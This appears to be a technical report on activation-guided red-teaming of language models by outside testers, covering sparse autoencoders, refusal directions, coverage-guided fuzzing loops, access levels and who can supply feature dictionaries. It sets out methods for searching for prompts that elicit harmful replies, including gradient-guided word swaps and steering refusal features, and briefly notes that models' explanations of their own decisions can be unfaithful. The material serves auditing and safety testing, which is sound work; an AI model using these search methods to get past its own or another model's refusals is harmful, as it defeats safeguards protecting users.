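# Access to model internals as a condition for activation-guided red-teaming by external testers

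## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the degrees of access to a model

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI model behave harmfully. Most red-teamers send a prompt, read the reply and decide what to try next. In activation-guided red-teaming, the tester also looks at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and uses them to choose the next prompts. A developer can do this with its own model at any time. External testers, who are people or bodies outside the developer, can do it only if someone gives them access to the activations. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, usually keep activations private.

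A tester who sees only a chat model's replies cannot tell whether two refusals came from the same internal mechanism. Suppose the model politely refuses to help with a burglary and then to diagnose a rash. The tester learned little from the second prompt if one mechanism produced both refusals, but if there were two, both need probing, since either could fail while the other holds. A refusal may also come from a filter, a separate program that screens prompts and replies, rather than from the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest of it.

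There is good evidence that refusals can differ in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) gathered prompts for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and ran them through three downloadable models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each kind, they averaged the activations over the prompts that called for refusal and subtracted the average over harmless prompts to get a "direction". They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs came close to 0. The kinds also had a lot in common. Pushing a model along any of the directions made it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones,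 and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. Someone who carefully reads only the replies can therefore pick up only hints of the internal differences. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in which several directions affect refusal while barely affecting one another. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about larger ones.

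### One prompt, followed through a model

When the model receives the burglary prompt, it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention first brings in information from other tokens in the text, so that the numbers for "lock" reflect the word "pick" before it. A block of neurons then transforms the result, with each neuron computing a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the model produces a score, or logit, for every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and chooses one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

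The weights are the multipliers in the model's calculations. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt, and they are lost afterwards unless someone records them. Even small models produce many activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) covers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which pass 512 and 1,024 numbers per token, respectively, from one layer to the next.

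Gradients require an extra calculation that runs backwards through the model. The tester picks a value *y*, such as the probability that the reply opens with "Sorry", and calculates how a small change in any earlier number would affect it. For a single activation *hᵢ*, the gradient is ∂*y*/∂*hᵢ*. If it equals 0.3, raising *hᵢ* by 0.01 would raise *y* by about 0.003. The same calculation works for weights, which is how models are trained, and for the numbers that represent a token in the prompt. Gradients are harder to apply to text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Casper and colleagues describe how attackers instead use gradients to guide which word swaps to try, or optimise a smooth approximation of the text.

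### From activations to features

A person can learn very little from reading a list of 512 numbers. Examining one neuron at a time doesn't solve this, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap.

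A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations as a few active features out of a large set, and the full set is its dictionary. The part that does the rewriting, the encoder, is one line:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

Here *h* is the activation vector, the list of numbers the model computed at one layer for one token. The result *f* is a longer list, mostly zeros, with one entry per feature showing how strongly that feature is present. The offset *b* is fixed and subtracted from every activation vector, *W* is a table of learned numbers with one row per feature, and *c* shifts each feature's score up or down. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a toy case where *h* − *b* is (3, 1), a feature whose row in *W* is (1, 0) scores 3, and *c* = −1 lowers this to 2, so the feature is active. A feature with the row (−1, 1)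 scores −2, which the same *c* lowers to −3 and ReLU turns into 0.

The decoder, the other half of the network, reconstructs the original activations from the features as *h* ≈ *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …, where *dᵢ* is feature *i*'s direction in activation space. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises a large sum of the feature values *f*, and this penalty keeps most features off. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

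The formula is the basic version. A later version in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread drops the subtraction of *b*, and Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a set-up with a learned threshold for each feature. Both still take *h* as input, so *f* cannot be computed without *h*.

We can use *f* to partly answer the question about the two refusals. Joad and colleagues recorded *h* at the token just before the model's reply and compared which features were active across their 11 kinds of refusal. A small set of features recurred across all of them. A larger set was specific to one or a few kinds: some features went with terse replies like "I don't understand", others with legal disclaimers. They did this for only two of their three models because they could find no public dictionary for the exact version of the third. Dictionaries are expensive to train and do not always capture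 what matters, so access to *h* is not always enough.

### An idea from software testing

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs in the hope that one causes a crash. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps an input for further alteration only if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes how a well-known fuzzer does this. The fuzzer inserts counters at a program's branch points, records each jump from one branch to another, and keeps any input that produces a new jump. In a trial on a program that applies patches to text files, blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct jumps and fuzzing guided by jumps reached 2,070 in a comparable number of cycles. In a second trial, which began from a valid input and used only simple alterations, guidance by jumps raised the count from 1,409 to 1,734 but found no crash. The full method, which also tracks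 how often each jump occurs, found one.

The analogous method for language models measures coverage of the model's internals instead of its code. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 method that counted a neuron as covered once any test input pushed its output past a chosen threshold. Activation coverage is the share of neurons, or of ranges of their values, that a set of prompts has exercised. With a sparse autoencoder, the tester can count features instead, and dictionary coverage is the share of the dictionary's features that the prompts have activated. *Less is Enough* (2026) applies a similar notion to training data, defining coverage by the task-relevant features that generated texts activate. A red-teamer would send a prompt, record the activations, keep the prompt if it activated something new, and alter it to make the next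 batch. The red-teamer would also check the replies, because the harm still has to appear there.

Code coverage is only a loose analogy for neuron coverage. A line of code either runs or does not, and a bug in a line that never runs cannot cause a failure. In an ordinary neural network, every neuron computes a value for every prompt, so whether a neuron counts as covered depends on a threshold that someone chose. Sparse features fit the analogy better because most of them are zero for any given token, but which features exist depends on how the dictionary was trained.

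Coverage-guided fuzzing and activation-guided red-teaming both need access to internals. AFL++ normally adds its counters when the program is compiled, and Ren and colleagues had to restrict their study to models whose internals they could access.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper and colleagues applied the standard terms for degrees of access, which come from software testing and security, to AI audits. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs and analyses outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as sampling probabilities and "inner neuron activations". White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). They added the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly without being able to copy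 the weights, and "outside-the-box" for access to documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

Activation-guided red-teaming should count as grey-box work under Casper and colleagues' definitions, since it reads neuron activations. This fits the precedent in software testing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, classes AFL and similar tools as grey-box, though it describes the distinction as "not always clear". But Casper and colleagues' table of which techniques each kind of access permits marks interpretability work, which needs weights or activations, as impossible for grey-box auditors. This is probably because the table treats access to sampling probabilities as the typical grey box. A promise of "grey-box access" therefore may or may not include activations.

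Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make the promises more precise, partly to give content to the word "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice. They define three access levels, each of which also covers information about the model and time to test it:

- **AL1** is black-box. The tester can query the model, earlier checkpoints (saved versions from points during training) and variants without harmlessness training, read the raw chain of thought and switch the filters off.
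- **AL2** is grey-box. It adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its tokens, the log-probabilities of those tokens and the filters' responses.
- **AL3** is white-box. It adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the quantity that training pushes down) and full access to the filters.

The first two access levels give testers at least 20 business days, and the third gives them more. The placement of activations is ambiguous here too. Charnock and colleagues classify neuron activations as grey-box in their overview of access methods, but their list for AL2 omits them, and they appear only in AL3. A tester who wants to measure coverage therefore has to request AL3, the highest level, which also includes several things that measuring coverage does not require.

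### Five separate powers

The term "white-box" covers at least five different abilities. Describing what the tester can do, rather than relying on labels like this one, avoids much of the confusion.

| Power | What the tester can do | Label in Casper and colleagues | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Record *h* for a prompt; work out features and coverage | Grey-box by definition, de facto white-box by the table | AL3 |
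| Computing gradients | Find which small changes would raise or lower a chosen value | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Changing activations | Alter *h* partway through and see how the reply changes | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | De facto white-box | AL2 on custom data, AL3 with a custom loss function |
| Holding the weights | Copy the model and do all of the above alone | White-box | None |

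A tester needs only to read activations to measure coverage. Without gradients, the tester has to work as a fuzzer does, altering prompts and observing the results. Gradients would indicate which alterations to try, so the tester would need fewer queries.

Reading activations can show that a feature is active during every refusal, but not whether it causes the refusals or merely accompanies them. Changing activations provides better evidence. When Joad and colleagues amplified refusal-related features during generation, the models refused more, whereas amplifying randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect. The researchers do not call their interventions proof of cause. Changed activations can also put a model in a state that no prompt would produce, so testers still need to find a prompt that triggers the same failure before it is strong evidence about ordinary use.

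One kind of access to a model does not necessarily include another. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which Casper and colleagues cite, let customers retrain the model without seeing its activations, and a tester could have access to every activation without being able to change anything. Only access to the weights provides all the other kinds. The weights are also the only item a developer cannot take back once someone outside has a copy. Even AL3 does not list them, so what Charnock and colleagues call white-box access is close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

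Access to activations also comes in degrees. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gave simulated auditors a model's reply text, then log-probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. One task, scored by AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was to tell lies from honest replies in four open language models. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each later one added 0.01 or less. In another task, on small classifiers, the auditor had to spot a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The layer nearest the input added a further 0.05 in that task. Neither task is a search for new failures, so the figures do not carry over to red-teaming. They do show that a request for "access to activations" is too vague, since a dictionary trained on one layer needs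 only that layer, while neuron coverage of a whole model needs all of them.

Deeper access is not better for every purpose. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have, because auditors can attribute evidence from outputs to the system with the most certainty. This fits activation-guided red-teaming quite well, because testers use activations to guide the search, and the finding itself is a harmful reply.

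### Two hard cases

Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer and that developers often hide or summarise, as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under "Model internals", next to activations and gradients. The first classification fits the list of powers better, because a chain of thought is text that the model has written, and reading it gives a tester none of the five powers. It is still useful. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help separate a refusal from a real lack of ability and can expose dangerous reasoning. For the two refused prompts, it may well suggest a reason for each refusal. But it gives no coverage figure, and the written reason need not match the computation. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be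 unfaithful to how the models reached them.

The other case is a tester who sends prompts to the developer's server and gets activations back, but never the weights. This is grey-box access under the definitions of Casper and colleagues, and it becomes de facto white-box only if the tester can also run other processes on the model. It falls between AL2 and AL3 in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. The tester can only read activations, which is enough for activation-guided red-teaming if a suitable dictionary exists or neurons are adequate. Withholding the weights matters more for the developer's security than for the search, but it may not fully protect the weights. Casper and colleagues observe that sharing a small subset of them is unlikely to pose much risk, whereas some internal values, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.

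The server could even apply the encoder itself and return only *f*, not *h*. The tester could still measure dictionary coverage without a copy of the dictionary, but would have to trust the developer about what each feature means and whether the numbers came from the right model.

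## What a coverage measurement takes from the model

In a coverage-guided search, the tester needs to know whether each prompt produced a harmful reply and whether it activated anything in the model that earlier prompts did not. Any user can see the reply, so only the second check requires access to internals, and it requires much less than the weights.

### One round of the search

The loop has changed little since Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted it from software testing to neural networks. Ren and colleagues wrote a version for language models, which started from 1,000 ordinary test inputs and stopped after producing 10,000 altered ones. With a sparse autoencoder added, one round goes like this:

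1. The tester takes a prompt from a queue and alters it, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or changing the tense.
2. The model processes the altered prompt.
3. A program records the activations at chosen layers and tokens.
4. The encoder turns each recorded activation vector *h* into a list of features *f*.
5. The program compares the active features with a running record of every feature that earlier prompts activated.
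6. If any feature is new, the program updates the record and adds the prompt to the queue. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
7. The tester, or an automatic classifier, reads the reply and saves the prompt if the reply is harmful.

A coverage measurement requires choosing which numbers to record. In each layer, Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention step and the neuron block as neurons, both before and after each one's final multiplication by a table of weights. They leave out the values that attention uses to match tokens with one another. Another team could reasonably count differently and get a different figure for the same prompts.

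The model computes one vector per token, but the program needs one result per prompt. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's value over all the tokens, partly to reduce noise. *Less is Enough* instead takes each feature's highest value, after skipping the fixed text that a chat model's template puts before the user's words. These methods can give very different results. If a feature has the value 4 on one token of a 100-token prompt and 0 on the rest, its highest value is 4 and its average is 0.04. With a threshold of 1, the feature counts as active only if the highest value is used. Averaging could therefore easily miss a short harmful phrase in a long prompt. However, a long prompt has more chances to produce a high value, so a search that uses the highest value may drift towards longer prompts.

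Running a sparse autoencoder adds roughly one matrix multiplication at a single layer, a small fraction of the model's own computation, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025).

The comparison in step 5 needs a definition of "new". Almost every prompt produces an activation vector that differs from all earlier ones, so if any difference counted as new, the program would keep nearly everything. Odena and Goodfellow stored the vectors of earlier inputs and treated an input as new only if no stored vector lay within a set distance of its own. With neurons or features, the program can instead set a threshold and store one bit for each, recording whether its activation has ever passed that threshold. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, this record takes 8 kilobytes.

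The same prompt can occasionally be counted as new twice. Odena and Goodfellow point out that large sums on parallel hardware do not always give identical results, so a value close to the threshold could fall on either side of it. They accepted this and let their program store the input a second time.

Published loops also differ in what they do with a prompt that has already caused a failure. *TensorFuzz* saves it as a finding and, if it added coverage, also keeps it for further alteration. Ren and colleagues' algorithm saves it but never alters it again. A red-teamer who wants many variants of one attack would probably prefer the *TensorFuzz* rule, while Ren and colleagues' rule pushes the search towards prompts that have not yet caused a failure.

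### The two coverage formulas

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the simplest kind of activation coverage. They had found that for most of the neural networks they tested, one random input executed every line of the program's code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. For a set of test prompts *T* and a set of neurons *N*, the formula is:

activation coverage = (number of neurons *n* with max *aₙ*(*x*) > *t*) / |*N*|

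Here *aₙ*(*x*) is the value of neuron *n* on prompt *x*, the maximum is over all prompts in *T*, *t* is the threshold and |*N*| is the number of neurons. The formula in *DeepXplore*, read literally, counts only neurons that every input activates, but the paper's text and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) both count neurons that at least one input activates.

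Dictionary coverage has the same form, with features in place of neurons:

dictionary coverage = (number of features *i* with max *fᵢ*(*x*, *j*) > *δ*) / *K*

The value *fᵢ*(*x*, *j*) is the strength of feature *i* at token *j* of prompt *x*. The maximum now runs over tokens as well as prompts. The threshold is *δ*, and the dictionary has *K* features.

Thresholds have a large effect on measured coverage. When Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 correctly classified test inputs through a Llama 2 model, neuron coverage was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. For BERT, an older and smaller model, it was 100%, 99.9% and 83%. If the threshold is too low, the first batch of prompts covers almost every neuron, leaving almost none for the search to target. Odena and Goodfellow cite an extreme case in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly every neuron in a small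 classifier. A coverage figure means little without its threshold, and a tester who receives only the figure has to rely on whoever chose the threshold.

Some versions count ranges of values instead of using a single threshold. *DeepGauge* (2018) divides the range between a neuron's lowest and highest expected values into *k* sections and counts how many of them the test inputs reach. If *k* is 10 and the inputs land in four sections, the neuron's coverage is 0.4, and the network's coverage is the average over its neurons. Testers normally find each neuron's range by running the training data through the model, so they need access to that data too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, call this intractable for large language models. Ren and colleagues did it for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the training sets for their tasks had between 25,000 and 4.5 million examples, far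 fewer than a language model's full training data. External testers usually have no access to the training data, but the developer could give them each neuron's lowest and highest values, or they could estimate the ranges from public text.

Benchmarks can also have high coverage and still test some concepts very thinly. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B to examine ten standard benchmarks. They averaged each feature's strength over tokens and called a feature missing if its score was below about 0.7% of the average feature's score. Only 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten benchmarks. But coverage was very uneven. English Premier League football was among the best-covered topics, while a feature labelled "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay" was among the least covered, though a red-teamer would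 care much more about it. The method also cannot reveal gaps for concepts the dictionary lacks, since it counts only the dictionary's features.

### Three prompts and eight features

Suppose a dictionary has eight features and the threshold *δ* is 1. Prompt A asks for help with a burglary, prompt B rewords prompt A, and prompt C asks for a diagnosis of a rash. The table gives each feature's highest value across the tokens in each prompt. The values are illustrative.

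| Feature | A: burglary | B: burglary, reworded | C: rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Request for instructions | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Legal risk | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Illness | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Professional advice | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Fiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemicals | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Computer code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prompt A activates theft, request for instructions and legal risk, so coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the program keeps the prompt. Prompt B activates only theft and request for instructions. Neither is new, so coverage stays at 3/8 and the program discards the prompt. Prompt C adds illness and professional advice, which raises coverage to 5/8, or 62.5%, and the program keeps it. The next prompts should target fiction, chemicals or computer code.

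With a threshold of 0, the program would keep prompt B because professional advice is weakly active in it, and the three prompts together would cover 6/8. With a threshold of 2, the program would also keep prompt B, but because of its stronger request for instructions, and coverage would end at 3/8. The threshold therefore affects which prompts the program keeps as well as the final coverage, and a higher threshold does not always discard more prompts.

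The order of the prompts also matters. If prompt B came first, the program would keep it and then keep prompt A for the legal risk feature. Coverage would still end at 5/8, but the queue would hold three prompts instead of two. Some more elaborate measures are less stable. When Ren and colleagues tested one based on how neurons vary together, the coverage figure itself changed with the order of the inputs.

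### Counting only the features that matter

In the example, the harmless rash prompt raised coverage more than the reworded burglary prompt did. This is a serious weakness for a red-teamer, and *Less is Enough* shows one way to reduce it. The researchers wanted to find gaps in fine-tuning data, so they counted only features relevant to a given task. They collected the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, summarise them and judge whether the feature was relevant. For the task of detecting toxic requests, GPT-4o mini marked a feature whose passages were all about robbery and burglary as relevant, and a feature that responded only to the word "According" as irrelevant.

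The researchers then compared two sets of text: an anchor set, which represents the task, and the generated data under examination. Their measure, feature activation coverage, is:

FAC = (relevant features active in the generated data) / (relevant features active in the anchor set)

A feature counts as active if its value exceeds *δ* on at least one token in the texts. For toxic requests, the researchers used an anchor set of 8,637 examples to find 214 relevant features that the starting data did not activate. They had a language model write new examples for each missing feature, ran them through the target model and kept only those that activated the feature strongly enough. This filtering is close to the keep-or-discard step of a red-teaming search, except that it targets a named feature instead of accepting any new one.

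Suppose that in the eight-feature example theft, legal risk, fiction and chemicals are relevant, and that the anchor set activates all of these except fiction. The three prompts activate theft and legal risk, so FAC is 2/3, and the rash prompt no longer contributes. The formula is flawed because its numerator can include relevant features that the anchor set lacks, so FAC can reach or exceed 1 while gaps remain. For example, a new prompt that activates fiction would raise FAC to 3/3, although no prompt has activated chemicals. The flaw doesn't affect the researchers' search, which uses the list of missing features, but a tester who reports FAC should also report that list.

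Measuring coverage requires little from the model. The researchers recorded activations at one layer, the 16th, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and passed them through a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which at most 20 could be active for any token. They trained this autoencoder themselves on about 113 million tokens of text. The measurement required no gradients and no changes to the model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned models only to test whether the new data was useful. For toxic requests, FAC, the coverage measure, had a correlation of 0.95 with the performance of the resulting classifier. This is good evidence that the measure identifies useful training data, but it doesn't show whether coverage also tracks failures in red-teaming.

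### Which powers each signal needs

The table below shows which of the five powers a tester needs to use each of four search signals. "Other three powers" means changing activations, fine-tuning and holding the weights.

| Signal | Reading activations | Computing gradients | The other three powers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yes, at every layer it counts | No | No | A threshold |
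| Dictionary coverage | Yes, at the dictionary's layer | No | No | A sparse autoencoder and a threshold |
| Score from selected neurons | Yes, at those neurons | No | No | Harmful and harmless prompts for selecting the neurons |
| Gradient guidance | Usually, to choose a target | Yes | No | A way to turn gradients into changes of wording |

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from selected neurons to estimate how strongly the model has recognised a prompt as harmful, before the model has written any of its reply. The score is a weighted sum of activations, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, so someone who can read the activations can calculate it. The method also uses gradients to find which words to change.

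*DeepXplore* used coverage and gradients for different purposes. Its program used coverage to track which neurons were still inactive and picked one of them. It then used the gradient of that neuron's value with respect to the input to work out how to change the input so that the value would rise.

A tester can also measure coverage without a dictionary. Wei and colleagues ran a small calibration set of harmful prompts through a model and recorded the activations at one layer. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those activations varied most. A new prompt's score on direction *vⱼ* is *vⱼ* · (*h* − *μ*), where *h* is the prompt's activation vector and *μ* is the average over the calibration set. Coverage depends on which of these directions, and which combinations of them, the test prompts activate. The method was designed partly to keep paraphrases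 and harmless prompts from raising coverage. Neuron coverage cannot prevent this, because almost any change of meaning activates different neurons. The method needs only one layer's activations for the calibration and test prompts, but it will probably miss kinds of harm that are absent from the calibration set.

Some published coverage measures require more access than this. Ren and colleagues describe one, causality-aware coverage, that estimates which neurons influence which others by shrinking the values of some neurons and recalculating the output of another. To use it, a tester would need either to change activations or to hold the weights of the layers involved. Ren and colleagues left out two other measures that trace the importance of each neuron backwards through the network, partly because the access they require is often impractical in testing.

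Researchers who study coverage also disagree about what "white-box" means. Pei et al. and Wei et al. call their measures white-box, but Ren et al. reserve the term for measures that require gradients, which makes neuron coverage "non-white-box".

A tester who holds the model's weights can compute neuron coverage, dictionary coverage and a score from selected neurons, but does not need the weights to do so. The formulas use only activations, thresholds and, for dictionary coverage, the encoder's parameters. Someone has to hold the weights to run the model, but that can be the developer. Most researchers use open-weight models because that is the easiest way to get activations, not because the method requires it.

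### From 16 megabytes to one bit

The tester has to receive less data if the developer's server does more of the processing first. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next, and each number takes two bytes. The activations at one layer take 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 megabytes. The server could instead run a sparse autoencoder on those activations and send only the active features. If there are 50 active features per token and each takes six bytes (four to identify the feature and two for its strength), the tester receives 1,000 × 50 × 6 bytes, or 0.3 megabytes.

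The server can reduce the answer further by replacing the strengths and positions with one bit per feature, showing whether it was active anywhere in the prompt. It can instead send only the number of newly activated features, or only the decision to keep or discard the prompt. The table gives illustrative sizes for one prompt and for a search of 10,000 prompts, assuming a dictionary of 65,536 features.

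| What the server returns | One prompt | 10,000 prompts | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at one layer | 16 MB | 164 GB | Apply any dictionary or threshold |
| Active features at each token | 0.3 MB | 3 GB | Choose the threshold and see which words activated a feature |
| One bit per feature | 8 KB | 82 MB | Keep the coverage record and aim at missing features |
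| Number of new features | 4 bytes | 40 KB | Rank prompts by how much they added |
| Keep or discard | 1 bit | 1.25 KB | Run the basic search |

The raw activations for one prompt are about 130 million times larger than the one-bit answer, yet the basic loop runs on either. In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow made a similar point about their own program, which looked up the closest earlier activation vector but needed only to check whether any earlier vector was close enough. They suggested a compact data structure that would do just this check, though it would sometimes reject an input that was new. They suggested it for speed, not secrecy, and did not test it.

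A one-bit answer doesn't show which feature was new, so the tester can't aim prompts at the remaining gaps the way *Less is Enough* did. It also doesn't distinguish a prompt that activated one new feature from one that activated fifty. And the tester can't try another threshold afterwards, even though thresholds strongly affect the result. One bit per feature seems a better compromise for most searches. It is still 2,000 times smaller than the raw activations, and with a list of feature labels the tester can see what remains uncovered.

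Some signals can't shrink as far unless the server does more of the work. The measure based on how neurons vary together needs a table with an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 67 million entries for 8,192 neurons. That table can't be computed from bits that record only whether each neuron was ever active. A gradient with respect to the prompt's token vectors is as large as the raw activations, 16 megabytes in this example. A server could reduce it to 2 kilobytes by returning one number per token for how much that position matters.

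The size of an answer is only a rough guide to how much a developer reveals, since many small answers can together leak information. Smaller answers also require more work from the developer. To return a single bit, the server has to run the encoder, apply the threshold and store every feature that the tester's earlier prompts activated. It also needs a dictionary, and making one takes far more data than using it. The 113 million training tokens in *Less is Enough* correspond to more than 900 gigabytes of activations, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number.

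## Who can supply the sparse autoencoder

A tester who can read every activation in a model still cannot measure dictionary coverage without a dictionary for that model. The developer may not have one, or may have one only for a different layer or an older version of the model. Testers therefore need to request activations and a dictionary separately, and a developer can grant one without the other.

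### What training one takes

To train a sparse autoencoder, a team must first record the activation vector at one place in the model for every token of a large body of text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Alibaba for three small Qwen3 chat models. The team sampled 10 billion tokens of educational web text, trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for evaluation. They used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs.

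They also had to choose where to record, how many features each dictionary would have and how many could be active at once. In each layer of the two smaller models, they recorded the output of the attention step, the output of the neuron block and the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they tried dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target average of 80 or 160 active features per token. With 28 layers, covering every combination takes 28 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 336 dictionaries.

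Storage can be a bigger obstacle than GPUs. Qwen3-1.7B passes 2,048 numbers per token between layers. At two bytes each, 9 billion tokens produce about 37 terabytes of activations at one place in one layer, and about 3 petabytes at all 84 places. A team can avoid storing them by training the dictionary while the model runs, but must then rerun the model for each new dictionary. A finished dictionary of 65,536 features for this model has about 268 million parameters and takes up only roughly half a gigabyte, so a developer who has already trained one can hand it over easily.

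Larger projects require far more resources. Google DeepMind reported storing about 20 pebibytes of activations to make Gemma Scope, its 2024 release of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, it reported storing about 110 petabytes and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, and OpenAI's for GPT-4, with 16 million features and 40 billion training tokens, are among the largest single dictionaries that developers have described for closed models. Both date from 2024, and the models they were made for are much weaker than today's.

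On attention outputs, He and colleagues found that their 65,000-feature dictionaries recovered the model's performance less consistently than their 16,000-feature ones. They suggest two explanations, both of which would distort coverage. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so "burglary" might become "picking locks", "disabling alarms" and "selling stolen goods". Prompts about picking locks could then cover 100% of the burglary features in one dictionary and 33% in another. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates instead of a broad one in some cases where the broad one should. A program could then list "theft" as uncovered after hundreds of prompts about shoplifting, because each prompt activated a shoplifting feature instead of the theft feature. Coverage percentages from different dictionaries are therefore not comparable,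 even for the same model.

### Why a dictionary belongs to one model

The encoder compares an activation vector with a set of learned directions, and those directions are meaningful only in the model it was trained on. Suppose one model represents theft along (1, 0) and another represents it along (0, 1). An encoder trained on the first would score the second model's theft prompts at zero and would respond instead to whatever the second model represents along (1, 0). There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to use the same directions. Their vectors often also have different numbers of dimensions, in which case the encoder will not run. For similar reasons, an encoder trained on layer 10 can't simply be used on layer 20.

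A dictionary is more likely to transfer between versions of the same model, since later training starts from the earlier weights. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on base models, the versions that exist before chat training, to the chat versions. The dictionaries reconstructed activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but poorly for the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. A tester therefore can't assume that a dictionary will transfer, but can check by running some text through the new version and measuring the reconstruction error.

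Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the feature labels are still right. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can repurpose existing features in chat models. For example, a feature that once responded to legal advice might now respond to any request the model is about to refuse. Reconstruction error could stay low while the tester relied on an outdated label.

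In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models included some that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If the same is true of features, an old dictionary should describe much of a new checkpoint. However, frontier developers' later training is far more extensive than the fine-tuning in these experiments, and an old dictionary is most likely to miss whatever that training adds, which someone testing a new checkpoint would particularly want to find.

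### Three possible suppliers

The developer, the tester or a third party could train the dictionary.

| Supplier | What the supplier needs | Advantage for the tester | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compute and staff time | It fits the exact model under test | The tester has to trust the developer's choices |
| Tester, through an activation interface | Activations for hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and GPUs | The tester chooses the text, layer and size | It is slow, and each new model needs a new dictionary |
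| Public release | Usually an open-weight model | Anyone can inspect and criticise it | Closed models rarely have one |

Public releases are the cheapest option where they exist. He et al. list Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, all for models that anyone can download. Coverage is incomplete even for these models. He et al.'s own set covers only the residual stream of the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

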